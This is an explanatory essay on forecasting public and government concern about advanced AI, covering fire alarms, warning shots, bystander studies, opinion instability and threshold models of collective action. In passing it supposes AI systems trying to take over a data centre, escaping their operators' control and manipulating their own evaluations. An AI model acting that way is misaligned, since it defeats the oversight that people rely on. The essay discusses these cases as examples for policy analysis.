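# Forecasting when the public and governments will take advanced AI seriously, and whether warning events will lead to agreements

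## What is being predicted

People who study the risks of advanced AI mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match or exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work. They fear that someone will use such a system to do enormous harm, or that it will act against its operators' intentions and they will no longer be able to reliably correct or stop it. Many proposals for reducing these risks depend on governments, and the most ambitious call for an international agreement that limits what anyone may build. Such an agreement has little chance in present politics, so the proposals rest on a forecast, stated or not, that the public and governments will come to take the danger more seriously than they do now.

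If few people or governments act on a danger now, what can we infer about whether they will act later? The answer affects a good deal of practical work. Someone who expects indifference to last has little reason to spend a year drafting a treaty, while someone who expects sudden alarm would want to finish the draft beforehand.

Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* describes how advocates use the forecast to defend proposals that have no political chance. When challenged, they answer that a "wake-up call", some AI-driven event that makes people care in the right way, is coming. That may be true, but it would excuse almost any proposal, and nobody can check it against present politics. An online essay, *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, gives a reason to take the forecast seriously anyway. It argues that most people who are unconcerned about AGI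 either aren't really imagining it or assume it is far away. Their current attitudes are therefore poor evidence of how they would react to AGI itself, and this applies to people in government too. Neither position is very useful until it specifies whose attitudes will change, in what sense, and with what result.

### Four things called concern

"Concern about AI" can mean belief that AI is dangerous, support for a given policy, or action, such as a vote cast on the issue, a letter to a legislator, a bill or a cancelled product launch. It can also mean salience, which is how much the issue weighs with people when they vote, speak or set agendas. Salience, unlike belief, is relative. People have limited time and attention, as the political scientists at Good Authority point out, so AI can lose salience because fuel prices went up, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

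A newspaper could truthfully report the same person as alarmed about AI or indifferent to it, and as for limits on AI or against them, depending on which of her answers it printed. Suppose a pollster calls Dana, an invented nurse in Ohio. She says AI could quite possibly be a catastrophe for humanity, but that the country's most important problem is the cost of housing. She would certainly back a law that makes companies test powerful models before release, but not a treaty with China that also holds American companies back, because she thinks China would cheat. In November she votes on health care, and she has never written to anyone about AI. Her brother thinks talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense, but a company wants to build a data centre next to his farm, so he now goes to every council meeting and will vote on nothing else.

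Suppose a voter, Dana, already finds the idea of smarter-than-human machines frightening but cares more about housing. An AI accident need not change her belief, but it might make her give AI more weight relative to housing. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* predicts that members of the public who already share Dana's fear would feel more urgency without changing their beliefs. Doubting experts would have to change their beliefs, because their doubt rests on AGI being a long way off. The prediction that "concern will rise" therefore covers two different processes, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

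Salience is also hard to measure. Pollsters have long asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the answers were strikingly similar when the question asked about the most important issue instead. Even the "issue" answers mostly reflected how bad people thought conditions were, rather than how much the subject mattered to them. Few Americans named global warming in answer to the standard question, but more expressed concern about it when Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, changed the wording. A danger that lies mostly in the future should rank low when people are asked about today's problems, so a low rank for AI is weak evidence of how much it would matter to people once it looked close.

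### Whose concern, and what comes of it

An agreement depends on legislators, heads of government and AI companies as well as the public, and there is no reason to expect the same event to move them all. A legislator has to think about voters and organised interests. A head of government can open talks with a rival state while most voters are thinking about something else. An AI company can hold back its own release within a day, but not another company's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions which events would serve as warnings to which decision makers. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), a post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines a "Ram" as a point in time after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high "among the relevant audiences" that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable.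 Those audiences may be a country's elites, its general population, or both.

"Possible, though not inevitable" leaves open what anyone then does, and the range is wide.

| Outcome | What it commits anyone to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Little beyond the next meeting | The 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, which ended in a non-binding declaration |
| Voluntary pledge | A promise without legal force | The nuclear safety Action Plan that followed the Fukushima accident of 2011 |
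| Domestic law | Duties within one jurisdiction | The European Union's AI Act |
| Binding agreement | Legal duties between states | The two conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 |
| Agreement strict enough to reduce the danger | Legal duties that change the dangerous activity itself | The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |

The Chernobyl conventions illustrate the difference between the last two rows. States negotiated the conventions within five months, which is unusually fast, and they are legally binding. But they cover warning other countries of an accident and helping after one, not how anyone builds or runs a reactor. A similar AI treaty might require governments to tell each other when a system escapes its operators' control, but leave every company free to keep building such systems.

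Governments don't have to take these steps in order. A country can pass a law without negotiating with anyone, and international talks can go on for decades without leading to legislation. Vague questions can make forecasts misleading. One more summit would be enough to resolve "Will governments take AI seriously by 2030?" as yes. Someone who predicted this could then claim to have been right, even though the proposal that relied on the prediction needed a step three or four rows further down.

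### Fire alarms, warning shots and focusing events

In writing about AI, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that people should take a danger seriously. Everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, which lets people act without fear of looking foolish. The metaphor goes back to Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The signal doesn't have to involve harm. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, but there was no such prior agreement, so the result could not work as a fire alarm. A forum post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*,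 includes the suggestion that people agree in advance on an event that would count as a tipping point for action.

A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of global catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is real. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but is stopped before it does significant harm. Usage varies widely. According to the same page, some people apply the term to any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and others only to disasters with consequences like mass death. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves it for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one by frightening people. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot "convincing" if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development.

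It is safer to define a warning shot by what the event shows about the danger than by the reaction to it, because the reaction is what we want to forecast. If an event counted as a warning shot only once it had raised concern, "warning shots raise concern" would be true by definition, so it would not be a forecast.

Political scientists have an older term, focusing event, which John Kingdon coined in 1984 and Thomas Birkland later made more precise. Birkland defines it as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular place or group, or points to possible future harm to one, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a standard example, broke a long deadlock in the United States Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland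 writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw.

One event can fit all of these terms, or only one. Suppose an AI system blacks out a region for a week and half the experts on television blame the grid operator. The blackout does real harm and may well be a focusing event for energy policy. But it fails as a fire alarm, because many people may privately conclude that AI is dangerous without knowing whether others agree, and speaking up still feels risky. COVID-19 may also fit one term but not another. AISafety.info treats it as a possible warning shot about biological risks, while DeLeo and colleagues find it a poor fit for a focusing event because it was not sudden, experts expected it, and it was not confined to one area.

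### From an event to an agreement

Six things have to happen for a warning event to lead to agreements on AI, and any one of them can fail to happen even if the other five do.

1. An event occurs in time, while people can still correct the systems involved. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument that an AI able to kill everyone would not commit the clumsy errors that give people a second chance, so any warning has to come from a much weaker system. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about getting one, because AI abilities have turned out uneven and a sudden leap to superintelligence looks less certain than early writers assumed. The AI incidents of 2026, none of them catastrophic, favour that view.

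2. People recognise the event, trace it to AI and see the larger danger in it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, *Will there be warning shots?* suggests, AI companies might reply that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better defence. Formal procedures for recognising serious incidents have little record to stand on. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), no earlier work had tested such criteria against real incidents to see whether they catch what they should. And sceptics may simply not be very impressed. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports a study in which they expected that incidents killing 100,000 people, or doing over $10 billion of damage, would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.25%. That is what they predicted about themselves,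 of course, and people who have just lived through such a thing may think differently.

3. Attention rises and lasts. Most disasters produce a burst of it, but the opening for new policy is roughly the period in which the public and the media are still following the disaster and the recovery, as DeLeo and colleagues describe it.

4. Governments act at home, and on the right problem. School shootings in the United States take up a great deal of political attention and do not often change policy. After COVID-19 the whole world was thinking about pandemics, and experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak, yet *Will there be warning shots?* found research that makes viruses more dangerous continuing "largely unfettered" in August 2025. The same page recalls that the United States answered the attacks of September 11 by, among other things, toppling a largely unrelated government in Iraq, which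 some officials had wanted to do already.

5. Rival states agree. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest in which the loser gets roughly nothing. In that model, a warning shot that makes both sides expect greater damage from a catastrophe barely reduces the pressure to deploy first. It works only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs themselves, for instance by bringing in liability rules. The result leans heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption, and a government that thought second place was tolerable would have more room to hold back.

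6. The agreement is adequate. Leicht recalls the fortified line that France had built against Germany, which German motorised forces went around through the Ardennes in 1940. The French had heard the earlier warning and spent heavily on it, and what they built was out of date.

The probability that all six steps succeed is the product of their individual probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The full sequence can therefore be unlikely even when each step is likely. With invented figures of 80% for every step, the product is about 26%, and with 70% it is about 12%.

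The steps are not independent, since an accident that kills people in several countries at once would probably raise most of the later probabilities together. There may also be more than one warning event, and three independent chances of 12% each give about a 32% chance of at least one agreement. But repeated incidents can also make agreement less likely, if people get used to them and stop treating them as news. The product also covers only agreements that follow a warning event. States negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without first having a major disaster in either place.

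## The fire alarm as a signal that it is acceptable to act

A fire alarm for AGI could raise concern without anyone getting hurt. Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay that no such alarm will ever sound. He was answering people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety and planned to start once AGI looked closer, and he asked what exactly they expected to see.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

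Yudkowsky argues that people who see an ambiguous sign of danger hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the danger itself. He offers a thought experiment to tell the two apart. Someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving within a certain number of years, and finds this too uncertain to act on, imagines that everyone on Earth gives the same odds and agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels easy in that world, uncertainty about AGI was not what held them back.

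Yudkowsky argues that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, because most alarms are false. Yet people who would stay seated at the sight of smoke get up when the bell rings. He infers that the bell works mainly by creating common knowledge, so that nobody who walks out will look like a coward, rather than by providing evidence of fire.

Yudkowsky then argues that nothing that happens before AGI will serve as such a signal. People can dismiss any machine's achievement by saying the task was easier than it looked. Expert opinion won't settle the matter either, because even experts close to success can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers call AGI distant largely because their own work feels hard, and that it will still feel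 hard shortly before AGI arrives.

So people who wait for the alarm will wait until it is too late. Yudkowsky thinks delay would be wrong in any case. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to arrive in thirty years, we would start preparing now. Yudkowsky also doubts that a government making many mistakes at once would suddenly start doing everything right after one more warning.

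He leaves room for more public concern than the essay's title suggests. He allows for a general panic, but expects it to come by coincidence, perhaps from a Hollywood film, and to focus on fairly trivial dangers. He does rule out a sign that everybody accepts. This distinction matters for forecasting because a government can act on a sign that half its experts think is silly.

### The smoke-filled room

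The evidence for the claim about embarrassment comes mostly from one experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore it, the figure fell to 10%. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%).

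If each member of a group had been as likely to speak up as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is a poor explanation for such a large gap between the expected and observed rates.

Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

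These answers fit two explanations. Yudkowsky thinks the students were trying not to look panicky. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that people don't see something as dangerous when those around them seem relaxed. The experiment doesn't clearly show which is right, and the two lead to different forecasts. If most people are already worried about AI and hiding it, a signal that worry is acceptable could lead many of them to say so within a week. If other people's calm has persuaded them that AI isn't dangerous, that signal won't do much, and they will need new evidence.

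A third possibility is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will go first and bear the burden. Yudkowsky discussed it in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. In another experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard what seemed to be a person having a seizure in another room. Those who thought four others could hear it too were less likely to help. Fear of looking foolish doesn't explain that result well, because none of the others could see what they did. An alarm might not help much with diffusion of responsibility either, since everyone in an office can hear the bell and assume that somebody else has called the fire brigade.

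Later research suggests that the bystander effect is less general than it first seemed. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to step in. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* summarizes such research more cautiously, describing the effect as weaker when people see the situation as dangerous. In CCTV footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public aggression. But a larger crowd is more likely to include someone willing to intervene, so this figure doesn't show whether the presence of others made each person less likely to do so.

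Embarrassment probably plays some part. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* found that people who had been drinking helped faster when others were present, as one would expect if an audience normally inhibits people and alcohol reduces that inhibition. The effect of other witnesses can also be very small. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a study of about 1,550 people in Spain, found that participants who read that other witnesses were present rated a violent scene slightly less severe (6.34 against 6.53), and their intention to help hardly changed. But participants were responding to a written scenario, and people may overestimate their willingness to help.

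The presence of other people seems to discourage people from acting most when a warning sign is ambiguous and nobody can yet see the harm, as is still the case with AI for most people.

### Three people and some smoke

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are sitting in a waiting room when smoke comes under the door. Each thinks there may well be a fire, and each would leave with at least one other person, but not alone. Ana looks up, sees the other two reading magazines, and decides it is probably nothing. She goes back to her own magazine, so Ben and Chloe see her reading when they look up. This is called pluralistic ignorance, because all three are privately worried but each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

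Now the receptionist whispers to each of them separately that the other two are worried as well. Ana then knows that Ben is worried, but not whether Ben knows that anyone else is. If he doesn't, he will stay in his chair, and she may end up leaving alone. A second round of whispers could tell her that he does know, but she still wouldn't know whether he knows that she knows. If the receptionist says it aloud to the whole room, their worry becomes common knowledge, because each of them hears it, sees the others hear it, and knows that the others have seen this too.

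They might still stay where they are. Each will leave if another does, so it is stable for everyone to leave, but it is also stable for everyone to wait for someone else to go first. They lack an understanding, formed before the smoke appeared, that a certain sound means it is time to leave. Most of us have that understanding about fire alarms because teachers drilled us in it as children.

Or Chloe could be a bit braver than the others. If she is willing to leave alone, Ben and Ana will have company, and everyone will leave without an alarm.

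### What real alarms do

Katja Grace (2021), who runs surveys of AI researchers, published a long reply to Yudkowsky called *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees that social pressure makes people respond too little to risks, but she doubts that alarms solve this problem, even for fires.

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which participants surrounded by calm actors stay in the room even though an alarm is also ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm sit and wait for someone to tell them what to do, then respond very quickly to a person in a safety vest. The evidence from these films is close to anecdotal. Dominic Abrams, the professor who appears in the first film, told Grace that the experiment was genuine but that his team never wrote it up.

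However, controlled studies support the same conclusion. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) tested 150 people one at a time with a fire alarm, some in a real room and some in a virtual copy of it. Compared with a control group, people were less likely to leave when a bystander ignored the alarm and more likely when the bystander responded. If the alarm had made it common knowledge that leaving was acceptable, the bystander should have made little difference.

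*Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped a bus in a tunnel and surrounded it with artificial smoke. The passengers talked about the smoke but did nothing. A siren alarmed them all, but they stayed in their seats. The first nine people got up only after a recorded voice told them to leave their vehicle and go to the nearest exit. That was only 14 seconds after the siren started, and the passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment, so they may have been waiting for instructions.

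Grace guesses that alarms mostly help people who have no other evidence of a fire, for instance because they are asleep. When an alarm gets people who are awake to leave a building, such as a school or a dormitory, she attributes much of this to authority. Somebody decided long ago that everyone must leave when the bell rings, and anyone who stays will have to deal with the university police, so leaving doesn't show how frightened you are. The noise also gives people a reason to leave even if they aren't afraid.

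Yudkowsky could answer that an order everyone has heard is a kind of common knowledge. That seems right, and it saves part of his account. But in that case everyone knows a rule that somebody made, which specifies what to do as well as permitting it. An AI achievement, however impressive, comes with no such rule.

### Other ways for a group to start

Grace also questions what the smoke experiment shows. There was no fire, so the students who stayed put were right, and three people who share their impressions may often judge a risk better than one person alone. People also hide reactions other than fear when they are with others. Grace would find it hard to get up from a questionnaire even if hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window. People may dislike standing out, whether or not it makes them look afraid.

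In Grace's experience, groups usually deal with a possible danger by talking about it. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, in a tone that makes clear he isn't worried. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke. If nobody laughs, the next remark can be a little more serious, and somebody goes to look. The conversation can also become less serious. Grace and some colleagues were once in a square abroad when they heard an enormous bang. The group joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and looked it up on her phone.

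The first person to act stakes some reputation on the danger being real, which makes it easier for the next person to act, as in sociologists' threshold models. After a while the worried people form a group. They get approval from one another and stop caring much about outsiders' laughter, so expressing concern begins to mark someone as a member of a side rather than as a coward. Grace thinks something like this happened with climate change. She also mentions the scientists who worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concern grew from a few people to a conference at Asilomar in California, and some colleagues opposed them to the end. She knows of no single event that gave everybody permission to act.

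A weaker form of Yudkowsky's claim about embarrassment still holds. Social pressure slows people down, especially the first few to act, but it does not prevent them from acting before an alarm. His advice not to wait also holds, because it depends mainly on how long the work takes. Grace objects only to using the missing alarm as a reason to act. She thinks someone whose honest best guess is that AI needs no attention should not change course merely because no alarm will come. Instead, she thinks they should re-examine the evidence and correct for their wish to seem relaxed.

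The two disagree less about AI itself than their argument about alarms suggests. In a footnote, Grace says she suspects that people will act together on AI too late. Gradual escalation is fine for a slow danger, but whether it is fast enough for AI depends on how quickly AI improves, which experiments with smoke cannot measure.

### Milestones that came and went

Yudkowsky's prediction that no achievement would serve as an alarm can be tested against later events. People have proposed several achievements as alarms, and machines have now reached most of the famous ones.

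Chess came first, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had expected this to require something like general intelligence. The machine had mostly needed fast search, and people usually concluded that chess was easier than it had looked.

Go was harder to dismiss. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using methods that looked much more general. Yudkowsky says the result changed his estimates significantly. Two days after the match ended, the South Korean government announced that it would spend about a trillion won on AI. The officials evidently weren't afraid of looking foolish, but the match had made them want more AI, sooner, so an event can make it acceptable to take AI seriously without making anyone want to slow it down.

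At a conference not long before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored 50 to 60%. The forecast was just about correct. Systems passed 90% in 2019, some months after the two years were up, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

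The Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and has to say which is which, had been the best-known milestone since 1950. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego reported that when they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. By then ChatGPT had been publicly available for more than two years, and most people who cared already knew what talking to such a system was like. The olympiad gold medals followed a few months later, in July 2025. There was no prior agreement on what either result would mean.

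So Yudkowsky's prediction has held for every milestone on the list. This is decent evidence that the next benchmark result won't be an alarm either. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of event, such as harmful ones, because these milestones were all achievements that hurt no one.

One detail of his forecast has held up less well. He imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no machine could hold a truly sensible conversation. That objection has largely disappeared, and the disagreement has moved to other questions.

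It has become much less embarrassing to say that AI is dangerous. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was publicly calling for "pacing the frontier". Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes a private meeting some months earlier at which senior developers from several leading companies said that development might have to slow. She believed them, but thought it fair to ask whether companies leading the race had competitive reasons to want it slower. This history gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace, since concern became respectable gradually, through people who were willing to speak, and what they said was still open to argument.

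### Could someone build one?

Somebody had to decide how much smoke should set off a fire alarm, install the alarm and write the rule about leaving. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has an awkward decision to make, and getting people with authority to agree on what each result would mean and which precautions should follow.

People who make a rule early can be cautious with little embarrassment. A dean who requires students to leave whenever the fire alarm rings does not have to look frightened each time. Similarly, a minister could sign a rule about AI systems that don't exist yet without claiming that today's systems are about to kill anyone.

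Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes something like this between the United States and China. The two governments would agree on warning signs, and on particular steps in development that both would slow or pause when the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards. They would not negotiate how fast AI should move overall. Her warning signs include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing power. Since neither government trusts the other, she wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the sensible choice.

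Such a pact is much closer to a fire alarm than any game of Go, because it ties a response to the signal. The difficulty is deciding when words like "rapid" and "unusual" apply. For example, if the pact requires a pause once AI does half of a company's research, an American company might report 45% by its own method while Chinese officials count 60%. Someone must have the authority to settle the dispute, and both governments must accept the decision even when it hurts them. Wagman thinks independent evaluators inside AI companies could do part of this work, but points out that they don't solve the problem between rival states.

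Using such a pact as a forecast is also somewhat circular. An alarm was supposed to make states willing to agree, but here they must agree before there is an alarm. This first agreement might still be easier to get than a halt, since each side can hope the threshold is far away. The same hope also makes it easy to sign without intending to honor the pact.

### The price of a false alarm

People tolerate false fire alarms because leaving a building takes only ten minutes. Pausing AI development could cost a company billions, and the company could lose its lead if a rival kept going. Governments and companies will therefore want an AI alarm to be right far more often than a fire alarm, and they will treat anyone who raises a false AI alarm more harshly.

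People who warn sensibly will also often be wrong. Someone who speaks up whenever there is a 10% chance of disaster may be right to do so if the disaster is bad enough, but will look foolish nine times out of ten. They bear most of the embarrassment, while everyone shares the benefit when the warning is correct. That gives even people who aren't especially timid a reason to keep quiet.

People also learn from false alarms to take later ones less seriously. Khan (2021), in *Human Response During Fire Events*, says one reason people are slow to leave is that they suspect the alarm is only a test or drill. Grace evacuated an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire.

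Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect trust in a 2015 experiment, published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, but telling participants the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. AI policy differs from salting roads, which is a small, repeated choice with quick feedback. Still, the result suggests that forecasters who give an event a one-in-ten chance will keep more credibility if a year passes without it than forecasters who said it was coming.

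## Why present opinion is a weak guide to later opinion

Most people who are asked about AI think of the AI they have used, and *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* bases its argument on this. The essay was posted on the forum LessWrong when OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at some length before it answers, was new. Warnings about advanced AI concern systems that have lasting goals and pursue them in the world without waiting for instructions. The chatbots available when the essay appeared had no lasting goals and did nothing between conversations, so users could be impressed by them without wondering what they were planning.

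The essay also assumes that people become alarmed once they picture a machine with goals. Its evidence is mostly anecdotal. People outside the field who hear that companies are building something smarter than humans are often shocked, apparently because they think of AI in films, while machine-learning researchers think of the systems they work with and scoff. According to the essay, most of these researchers doubt only the timing, so opinion could shift fast once AGI visibly arrived. Most people would not need to look closely, as long as a few found the new system creepy and told their friends.

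The claim about researchers looks like the weakest part. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known doubters, has long said that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. But he also argues that engineers could build a human-level machine with guardrails that keep it under control. The arrival of AGI might refute his view of language models without affecting his view that such a machine can be controlled.

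The essay, which describes itself as "somewhat dashed off", concedes that some people would fail to notice AGI even if it were in front of them. It also concedes that current attitudes provide some evidence about later ones, "but not much", and that public panic might make things worse. For instance, panic might slow American companies until China caught up and both sides began to cut corners on safety.

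Part of the essay's argument can now be tested, because AI agents that work for hours on their own have come into ordinary use since it appeared. If attitudes have moved only gradually in that time, either the remaining differences between agents and AGI matter a great deal, or people respond less to agency than the essay assumes. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* adds a little evidence about AGI itself, from a small repeated survey of American adults. They agreed that AGI was possible to build, agreed more weakly that anyone should build it, and mostly disagreed that it should have human rights. Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the strength of these answers changed, but the order of the three statements by level of agreement did not.

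### Answers without settled opinions behind them

Older research on other policy questions also gives reason to distrust present opinion. In the late 1950s, the political scientist Philip Converse and his colleagues asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing.

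Converse proposed in 1964 that some people have a firm view on an issue, while others have none and answer more or less at random. If 6 people in 20 have a firm view and the other 14 toss a coin each time, half of the 14 will match their earlier answer by luck. Together with the 6, that gives the observed 13. If so, fewer than a third of those who answered had an opinion. This model fitted the question about government and private business in housing and electric power almost perfectly, and the other questions somewhat less well.

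Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, suspected that people have too many thoughts about an issue rather than none. They used a survey that asked 457 Americans three questions about domestic policy in May 1987 and asked 360 of them again in June. One question was whether the government should guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. Interviewers also asked what came to mind. People who had to stop and think before answering made about four relevant comments on each issue. Around 40% gave reasons on both sides in a single interview, and about two thirds did so across both interviews.

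So a person can sincerely answer yes in May and no in June, because she thought of lazy neighbours one time and poor children the other. Zaller and Feldman found some evidence, which they called inconclusive, that a single dominant thought usually decides the answer. Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* turned this into a general theory, in which people answer from whatever comes to mind first, and the news and politicians largely determine what that is.

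Suppose a pollster asks Dana, the nurse in Ohio, about AI regulation in a week when a chatbot has helped her son with his algebra. She might well say there is enough regulation. If the pollster asked in the week after an AI system shut down her hospital's records, she would think of that instead, and so would most of the country. The polls could move a long way without anyone having learned much about AGI, and could move back when the hospital story left the news.

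Other researchers attribute more of the apparent change in opinion to the survey questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people's underlying attitudes are very stable, and that vague wording makes them look changeable. If he is right, better questions would make present opinion a better guide. Either way, politicians probably change their positions less than the public. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side after two years, though he inferred this from voting records rather than from repeated interviews.

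### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Some people keep firm views to themselves. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why major revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. The government can then appear secure until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger. A few more people speak up, which makes the opposition look stronger still, and support for the government collapses.

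This often produces pluralistic ignorance, which kept Ana, Ben and Chloe in their chairs. East Germans seem to have misled one another. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, a polling institute asked them whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalls that weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never live to see it.

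Kuran also attributes the surprise of Donald Trump's election and Brexit to hidden preferences. These are weaker examples. Polls before the Brexit referendum were close to even, so an ordinary polling error could explain the surprise even if few people lied.

His theory is also more useful for explaining why revolutions surprise us than for predicting when they will happen. Kuran points out that a revolution looks inevitable afterwards because it exposes conflicts that people had hidden. But we remember the governments that fell, and many disliked governments have lasted for decades. Someone who concluded from 1989 that every quiet country is about to have a revolution would make a lot of bad forecasts.

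For AI, the theory fits some groups better than others. Dana risks nothing by telling a pollster that AI frightens her, so she probably says roughly what she thinks. An engineer whose salary and shares depend on an AI company has a reason to keep quiet about such fears, and so does an official whose minister has promised an AI boom. Wagman's account of senior developers who said in a private meeting that development might have to slow is consistent with this. If there is hidden concern about AI, it is probably more common in companies and ministries than among the public, and ordinary opinion polls would miss it.

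### A hundred people in a square

A forecaster who knew everyone's true opinion might still be unable to predict what they would do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99.

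The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a pollster who interviewed the whole crowd beforehand would have found practically no difference between the two groups. Yet Granovetter expects newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one disturbed troublemaker among them.

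The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who are acting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Where that point lies depends on the whole spread of thresholds. Granovetter also tried a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When most people are close to the average, hardly anyone riots. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters creeps up to about six, and at a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100. The average is 25 throughout. If the same holds for AI, a public that became more divided about it could become much easier to set off, even if average concern did not change.

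Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Just over half of those crowds will produce no rioters or only one, because they lack someone with a threshold of 0 or 1. Granovetter also considers a city in which each incident has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot. The chance of at least one large riot in ten incidents is about 65%, and the chance of none in the first nine is 39%. Similarly, a public that has ignored nine AI incidents might still react to the tenth, even if its opinions haven't changed.

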